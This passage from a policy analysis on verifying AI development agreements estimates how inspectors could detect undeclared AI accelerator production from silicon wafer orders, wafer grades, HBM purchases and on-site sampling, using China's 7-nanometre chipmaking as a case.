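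### Comparison with world and national flows

World wafer shipment statistics would not reveal the programme. The shipments Evertiq reported for the third quarter of 2026 equal about 11.4 million 300 mm wafers a month. The programme's 48,400 wafers a month would be 0.4% of that, and its logic wafers alone would be 0.05%.

Statistics for leading-edge chips are not precise enough either. Epoch AI reports that its estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer shipments in 2025 are 4 to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. The difference is 5,000 to 11,000 wafers a month, so two careful estimates can differ by as much as the hidden programme's entire logic demand.

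The next table sets three versions of the programme's monthly demand for logic wafers against larger flows. In the older process, each accelerator uses four 400 mm² chips. The world capacity figure is SEMI's 2026 forecast. One of the two figures for China comes from SemiAnalysis, and the other from TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which cites the newspaper Nikkei. The Nikkei figure is presumably monthly.

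| Flow (wafers a month) | A million accelerators, Nvidia-like yields (5,600) | A million, older process (9,200) | 100,000, Nvidia-like yields (560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All silicon shipped worldwide (11.4 million) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.005% |
| World capacity at 7 nanometres and below (1.16 million) | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below, 2026 (60,000) | 9% | 15% | 0.9% |
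| China's output at 7 and 5 nanometres, early 2026 (under 20,000) | Over 28% | Over 46% | Over 2.8% |

A programme of a million accelerators would be large relative to China's advanced capacity, but outsiders disagree about the size of that capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated 45,000 wafers a month for SMIC alone at the end of 2025. Nikkei's figure for the whole country about two months later was less than half that. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and actual output. SemiAnalysis also expects SMIC to add 15,000 wafers a month during 2026 and 20,000 in 2027, so a hidden production line could be mistaken for ordinary growth.

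HBM is harder to hide at this scale. SEMI's *AI-driven Demand for HBM, DDR5 and Data Storage Lifts Memory Investment Outlook* (2026) forecasts that world memory capacity on 300 mm wafers will grow by 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, and the programme's DRAM would use about a third of that growth. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, slightly less than the programme would need.

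Sales data have already revealed one large, unusual set of HBM purchases. Epoch AI estimates how much HBM the four main American accelerator designers use and treats the rest of the market as unexplained. In the last quarter of 2024, the unexplained share rose to 36%, or about $2.65 billion, which matched reports of Chinese stockpiling. A year later the four designers were using 97% of supply, which left little for a secret buyer to take unnoticed. But this method relies on sales of finished memory, so it would miss HBM made in an undeclared plant.

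A site that has declared only old processes would be expected to receive no leading-edge wafers. Even the smaller programme would bring in about 22 boxes of them a month, and the larger one 224. The orders would also give early warning, since Epoch AI allows about five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the accelerator.

Tracking payments would probably help less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that intelligence agencies look for purchases of raw materials for AI, along with chips and other data-centre components. At the average wafer price in 2025, the programme's blank wafers would cost about $56 million a year, while a million accelerators at $40,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, would be worth $40 billion. The wafer payments are too small to stand out in a country's payments, although a bank might notice them in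 a small company's account.

### What a flagged order is worth as evidence

Suppose inspectors flag every order for leading-edge logic wafers large enough to supply one of these programmes. Suppose also that 200 fabs have declared only legacy production on 300 mm wafers, and one of them is secretly making accelerators. The figure of 200 is plausible, since SEMI tracks 424 fabs and lines of all kinds for 300 mm wafers. Assume that in a given year the hidden producer has a 90% chance of placing an order that inspectors would flag and a 10% chance of avoiding one, perhaps by using old stock or a different grade. If 2% of the lawful fabs also place such an order, inspectors would on average flag 0.9 hidden producers and 199 × 0.02, or about 4, lawful fabs. The chance that a flagged fab is the hidden producer is then 0.9 / 4.9, or 18%.

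With the other assumptions unchanged, that chance varies widely with the share of lawful fabs that order the grade.

| Lawful fabs that place such an order (assumed) | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged fab is the hidden producer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 39.8 | 2.2% |
| 2% | 4.0 | 18% |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 69% |

The next table applies Bayes' rule to three kinds of buyer. All the probabilities are assumed except those in the last column, which are calculated from the others. The prior probability is the same in each row so that the table shows only the effect of the wafer order.

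| Buyer | Prior probability | Chance of the order if hidden | Chance of the order if lawful | Probability after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known advanced fab | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Fab declared as legacy | 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 18% |
| Unknown buyer | 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 31% |

A wafer order from a known advanced fab doesn't change the probability of undeclared AI chip production, and the fab could hide accelerators among its many lawful chips. In 2025, the four main American accelerator designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, according to Epoch AI, and Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four combined.

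Huawei has already obtained chips on this scale from such a fab. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that TSMC made more than two million Ascend logic chips that ended up with Huawei, according to Wccftech. That is enough for a million accelerators with two chips each. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of processed wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo. TSMC would have ordered the blank wafers in the usual way, so its supplier would have had no reason to notice anything unusual.

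Quantities may be more useful than grades at these fabs. If a fab declares 100,000 wafer starts a month and buys 105,600 wafers, the excess could supply the larger programme. Assume that inspectors would find an unexplained excess of this size at 80% of fabs with such a programme and at 30% of lawful fabs, which also build up stock. Finding one would raise the probability that a fab has such a programme from 0.5% to only 1.3%. If counting the stock reduced the share of lawful fabs with an unexplained excess to 3%, the probability would rise to 12%. The smaller programme would produce an excess of only 0.6%, which ordinary scrap could easily explain. Stock counts would be practical if there were few fabs to visit. The TSMC process generation used for most AI chips probably runs in only two or three plants, according to notes on a draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on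 AI risk.

For a fab declared as legacy, the 2% is the most uncertain number, because suppliers may fill legacy orders with wafers from their best lines and a chipmaker may be upgrading lawfully. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that a division of Hua Hong can now make 7-nanometre-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is about the size of the larger programme's logic line. If Hua Hong were slow to update its declaration, its first orders would look much like a violation, and an inspector would have to see what the new line was making to tell the difference.

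The prior probability is especially hard to estimate for an unknown buyer. Such buyers include wafer traders, research institutes and new chipmakers, and few should want thousands of leading-edge wafers a month. After the order, the probability that the buyer is a hidden producer would be 65% if 1 in 50 unknown buyers were hidden producers, but 4% if only 1 in 2,000 were. Smaller orders are weaker evidence because research lines and traders might place them. If 5% of lawful unknown buyers ordered enough for the smaller programme, the 31% in the table would fall to 8%.

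The case would be much stronger if inspectors also linked the unknown buyer to large purchases of HBM, or to about six times as many polished wafers for DRAM. If half of hidden producers could be linked to such purchases, but only 2% of lawful buyers with flagged orders could, the probability would rise from 31% to 92%. The 2% is again an assumption, and it would be too low if many of those lawful buyers were new companies building ordinary accelerators.

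## Whether AI chips could be made on other wafer grades

Whether a hidden producer must order leading-edge wafers depends on why fabs order them. If AI chips can't be made on lower grades, every producer will have to order leading-edge wafers and will appear in some supplier's records. If fabs pay for better wafers only to raise profits, a government that cares little about profit could use a cheaper grade, and its orders would resemble those of a firm making car chips.

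### What a fab loses with a lower grade

The table shows the main loss to a fab from relaxing the specification for each property. The entries are judgements based on physics and the limited public evidence, because chipmakers rarely publish these losses.

| Property | Main loss with a lower grade | Alternative | Need or preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm diameter | Use of immersion and EUV scanners | Adapting a few machines | Close to a need |
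| Site flatness | Yield, where the surface is out of focus | Sorting the wafers | Mostly preference |
| Edge flatness | Yield near the rim | Leaving the outer ring unused | Preference |
| Warp | Overlay | Measuring and correcting each wafer | Preference |
| Nanotopography | Yield, and time spent adjusting the polishing | A different pad, liquid or film | Preference |
| Few crystal pits | Yield | Annealing, epitaxy or slow crystal growth | Probably a need |
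| Epitaxial layer | Yield and reliability | Annealed or nearly pit-free polished wafers | Preference |
| Oxygen and BMDs | Reliability | A cleaner fab | Preference |

For most properties, using a poorer wafer would cost the fab money but wouldn't stop it from making the chips. Suppose a poorer edge makes another 3 mm of the rim unusable, leaving room for about 57 chips of the largest size instead of 60. If each chip is worth $250, the fab loses $750 to save perhaps $30 on the blank wafer. No commercial fab would accept that.

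Suppliers describe the differences between grades as large. The Chinese wafer maker National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG, 沪硅产业) says in its *2024年年度报告摘要* (2025) that limits on crystal defects, impurities, flatness and warp tighten with each process generation, and that some differ by several orders of magnitude. That may be true of impurities, but the site flatness limit in the ITRS forecast tightened only about sixfold between 2007 and 2022. There seems to be no public study of how much yield or overlay accuracy a leading-edge fab would lose with less flat wafers.

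Apart from diameter, crystal pits come closest to physically preventing AI chip production on other wafer grades. At an estimated 10 pits per square centimetre, an 800 mm² chip on an untreated wafer would have about 80. If one pit in 1,000 is fatal, 92% of chips would have no fatal pits. If one in 100 is fatal, 45% would have none, and at one in ten almost no chip would work. Chipmakers don't publish the fraction of pits that are fatal, so it is unclear whether using such a wafer would only waste some of the chips or would make production impossible.

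However, a fab can deal with pits by heat treatment instead of adding an epitaxial layer. In *Morphology Change of Artificial Crystal Originated Particles* (2000), Bearda, Mertens and colleagues tested several treatments on wafers with artificial pits. Heat treatment and epitaxy both smoothed or removed the pits, so that they no longer weakened the gate oxide. Polishing rounded only some of the pits' edges. In their modelling study, Bearda and colleagues attributed most gate-oxide failures to voids that reach the surface, so repairing only the surface may be enough.

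Like pits, metal contamination can reduce reliability. Teo, Lim and colleagues (2001), in *Suppression of metal contamination by gettering*, found that gate oxides failed more often on polished wafers than on epitaxial ones because of metal contamination rather than the silicon surface. Processing had contaminated both kinds of wafer, but oxygen precipitates in the substrate of the epitaxial wafers trapped the metal. A polished wafer that trapped metal better might have done as well, though gate oxides have changed a great deal since 2001.

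Changing grade also takes time. NSIG told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026) that customers need one to two years to approve a 300 mm wafer and bring it into production. This delay mainly discourages working fabs from switching, since a new fab has to approve some grade anyway.

### China's 7-nanometre-class chips

China is the closest real case of a country making AI chips under restricted supply. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) reports that SMIC's poor yields on 7-nanometre-class chips weigh on its margins, and analysts cited in *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips* also call the yields weak. These yields do not show that SMIC uses poor wafers. heise online points to another cause, the repeated exposures that a fab without EUV needs.

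A poor wafer takes up as much machine time as a good one, and China is short of machine time. This matters even though a government that tolerates these losses might also tolerate losses from cheaper wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Suppose a lower grade cut the yield of large logic chips from 60% to 48%. A programme making a million accelerators a year would then need 7,000 logic wafers a month instead of 5,600, and a quarter more scanner time. A fab short of machine time has good reason to use its best wafers for its largest chips, even if nobody expects it to make a profit.

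The public record does not show which wafers SMIC uses for AI chips. In November 2024 SUMCO's Hashimoto said that most wafers made in China were test wafers and that their quality was not necessarily good, according to TrendForce's *SUMCO* (2024). He added that chipmakers with close ties to the state had little choice but to use them. SUMCO competes with Chinese wafer makers, which have expanded quickly since then.

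Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese government wants domestic firms to supply more than 70% of the wafers that the country's chipmakers use. An industry executive said local wafers could already meet the needs of legacy chips, but that some advanced production still required foreign suppliers. SMIC has asked the companies that design its chips to accept domestic wafers, which would help prove those wafers in more applications.

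NSIG says it is the only domestic supplier of wafers for advanced processes to many of China's main fabs. It describes its mainstream logic product as a lightly doped epitaxial wafer, which fits the p/p− type that suppliers elsewhere recommend. But it doesn't define "advanced" or link these wafers to any AI chip, and it lists wafers for high-performance logic among the products it will focus on developing. SMIC most likely makes its AI chips on p/p− epitaxial wafers, many of them imported. This is an inference, and nobody has published a comparison of SMIC's yields on domestic and foreign wafers.

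Taking finished chips apart has not shown which wafer grade they were made on. The analysis firm TechInsights identified SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process by measuring the spacing of gates, fins and wiring in a Huawei phone processor, but these dimensions do not depend on the wafer grade. A laboratory might learn more by measuring oxygen at different depths below the transistors, since an epitaxial layer should still contain much less oxygen than the substrate.

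China's experience is also a poor test of whether other wafer grades would work, because the restrictions fall mainly on machines and chips. The Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) lists the four main parts of an American rule that took effect in November 2026: remote computing, chip exports, contract manufacturing and the repeal of an earlier rule. None of them covers blank wafers. As long as Chinese fabs can import good wafers, they do not need to try making AI chips on other grades.

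### Epitaxial layers grown inside the fab

An order for polished wafers does not prove that the finished chips will lack an epitaxial layer, because the fab might grow one itself. Leading-edge fabs already own epitaxial reactors, which they use to grow silicon-germanium next to the transistor channel and, for gate-all-around transistors, alternating films of silicon and silicon-germanium. These films are much thinner than the layer on a purchased epitaxial wafer and are usually grown at lower temperatures, but the basic process is the same.

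Wafer companies already treat adding the epitaxial layer as a separate step. SVMI lists epitaxy as a service alongside annealing and polishing. According to TrendForce's *China's 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator* (2026), the Chinese supplier Zhongxin Wafer makes 300 mm polished wafers at one base in the city of Lishui and epitaxial wafers at another.

Reactor capacity would not be a serious obstacle. Adding a 3-micrometre layer might take an estimated six minutes, including heating, cooling and cleaning. One chamber running continuously could treat about 7,200 wafers a month, so one or two chambers would be enough for the logic wafers in a million accelerators a year.

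Growing a high-quality epitaxial layer is harder, because the layer adds its own unevenness and its quality also depends on the silicon below. *Effects of Gettering on Epi Quality for CMOS Technology* (1987) reports that wafers gettered before epitaxy had layers with fewer defects and gave a higher yield of 16-kilobit memory chips. A fab that grows its own layers would therefore still want flat polished wafers with good gettering, and memory makers order wafers much like these.

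Epitaxial orders are a weaker signal if hidden producers can grow their own layers or use annealed wafers instead. Suppose 35% of other 300 mm buyers order p/p− wafers. If every hidden producer also orders them, an order multiplies the odds of hidden production by 2.9. If three in ten hidden producers use the alternatives, the factor falls to 2. The effect on buyers without such orders is more serious, because inspectors can no longer rule them out. For these buyers, a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would fall only to about 1 in 2,200.

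At a declared fab, inspectors could measure wafers instead of relying on order forms. They would take samples just before the fab prints its first pattern, after it has grown any bulk layer, and use the ion-beam test to measure how oxygen changes with depth. If the fab starts 100,000 wafers a month and an undeclared line uses 5,600 of them, a random sample of 50 would have a 94% chance of including at least one of the undeclared line's wafers. If the line used only 560, the chance would be 24%, and inspectors would need about 500 samples for a 94% chance. At roughly $100 each, 500 blank wafers would cost $50,000.

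Sampling has limits besides its price. It works only if inspectors can take wafers from every line in the fab, and they could not sample a secret fab. A single very flat wafer also proves little, because suppliers often deliver wafers much flatter than the order requires. Inspectors could test wafers at the supplier before shipment, but they would not see a layer that the buyer added later.

Testing wafers could reveal important trade secrets. A wafer's oxygen, nitrogen and BMDs contain clues to how the supplier grew and cooled the crystal, which could be useful to a rival. To limit this, inspectors could leave the instrument at the fab and take away only a yes or no on whether each sample matched the declared grade. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors work without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles, but thinks it unclear whether inspectors for an AI agreement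 could protect secrets as well.

### Wafers better than the product needs

The opposite problem is that a legacy fab might buy leading-edge wafers for innocent reasons, and it would pay little extra to do so. In *Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript*, Hashimoto put wafers at "a mere 3% of total cost" while recalling how customers had pleaded for more supply. The figure is rough but plausible. SEMI's figure for 2025 wafer revenue is 1.4% of the $795.6 billion in world chip sales that NSIG cites. Wafers would make up a larger share of manufacturing costs, because sales also cover profits and design work.

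If wafers make up 3% of a fab's costs and the better grade costs 1.3 times as much, buying it adds 0.9% to the fab's total costs. A fab might pay that to stock one grade for all its lines or to prepare for an upgrade. Suppliers also encourage it. NSIG, for example, plans to sell a larger share of high-specification wafers to raise its average price. Some very flat wafers are used as test wafers and never become chips. NSIG wants product wafers to reach 80 to 85% of its 300 mm sales within one or two years, which would still leave 15 to 20% as test wafers.

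Buying wafers with tighter specifications than needed has become more expensive in 2026. According to TrendForce, the leading suppliers began a second round of price increases in May, raising prices by about 5 to 8% for standard 300 mm wafers and 18 to 22% for wafers used in AI and high-performance computing. If the latter had cost 1.3 times as much as standard wafers before the increases, they would cost about 1.46 times as much afterward. These price categories don't show that accelerators have a grade of their own, since high-performance computing also includes ordinary server processors.

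An epitaxial layer that the product doesn't need is a larger expense. TrendForce's figures for another Chinese supplier, Lion Microelectronics, imply prices of about 795 yuan for each 300 mm epitaxial wafer and 333 yuan for each of its other 300 mm wafers in the first half of 2026. The lower figure may include cheap test wafers, which would exaggerate the gap. Taken at face value, these prices mean that a fab buying 100,000 unnecessary layers a month would spend an extra 46 million yuan (about $6.8 million) each month. Inspectors should therefore treat wafers that are flatter than necessary as weak evidence, but could reasonably ask a fab why it pays for epitaxial layers its declared products don't need.

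To use wafer grades as a sign of undeclared production, inspectors would have to compare the grades a fab buys with the products it declares, and fabs would have good reason to object. NSIG says it develops wafers with major customers while they are still working on new processes, so a detailed specification could reveal a process before its owner announces it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by asking only for the diameter, the type of layer and a broad quality class.

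NSIG's reply to the exchange suggests what a supplier is willing to disclose. The company published revenue shares for polished and epitaxial wafers at each diameter, and gave prices as an index. An inspectorate would need production volumes and customer names, but NSIG withheld its subsidiaries' volumes as trade secrets and identified nearly all of their largest customers only by number.

A change in the mix of wafers a fab buys may be a better sign of undeclared production than the mix itself, because a fab that has always bought better wafers than it needs will probably keep doing so. Suppose a fab buys 30,000 epitaxial wafers a month, give or take 3,000, and an undeclared line adds 5,600. In a single month, the increase is less than twice the normal variation, so it could be chance. If the variation is random from month to month, averaging over six months shrinks the variation to about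 1,200, and the increase stands out.

How soon inspectors would notice depends on how the fab buys wafers. NSIG says the industry's customers order monthly or quarterly, usually for the next one to six months, and now keep only 45 to 60 days of stock. However, NSIG said this to explain why two subsidiaries had short order books, and Hashimoto said SUMCO's sales don't show product trends in real time because of its long-term contracts.

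Lawful growth can produce the same pattern as a hidden production line. At Lion, epitaxial wafers rose from 54% to 67% of 300 mm revenue in a year, and epitaxial shipments more than doubled. Inspectors would have to ask many buyers to explain similar changes. If the monthly figures leaked, they would also show competitors and investors which products a fab was expanding. Suppliers could instead report only sustained increases above a set size. A threshold of 5,000 wafers a month would keep most small changes private and still catch a programme making a million accelerators a year, but it would miss one making 100,000 a year.
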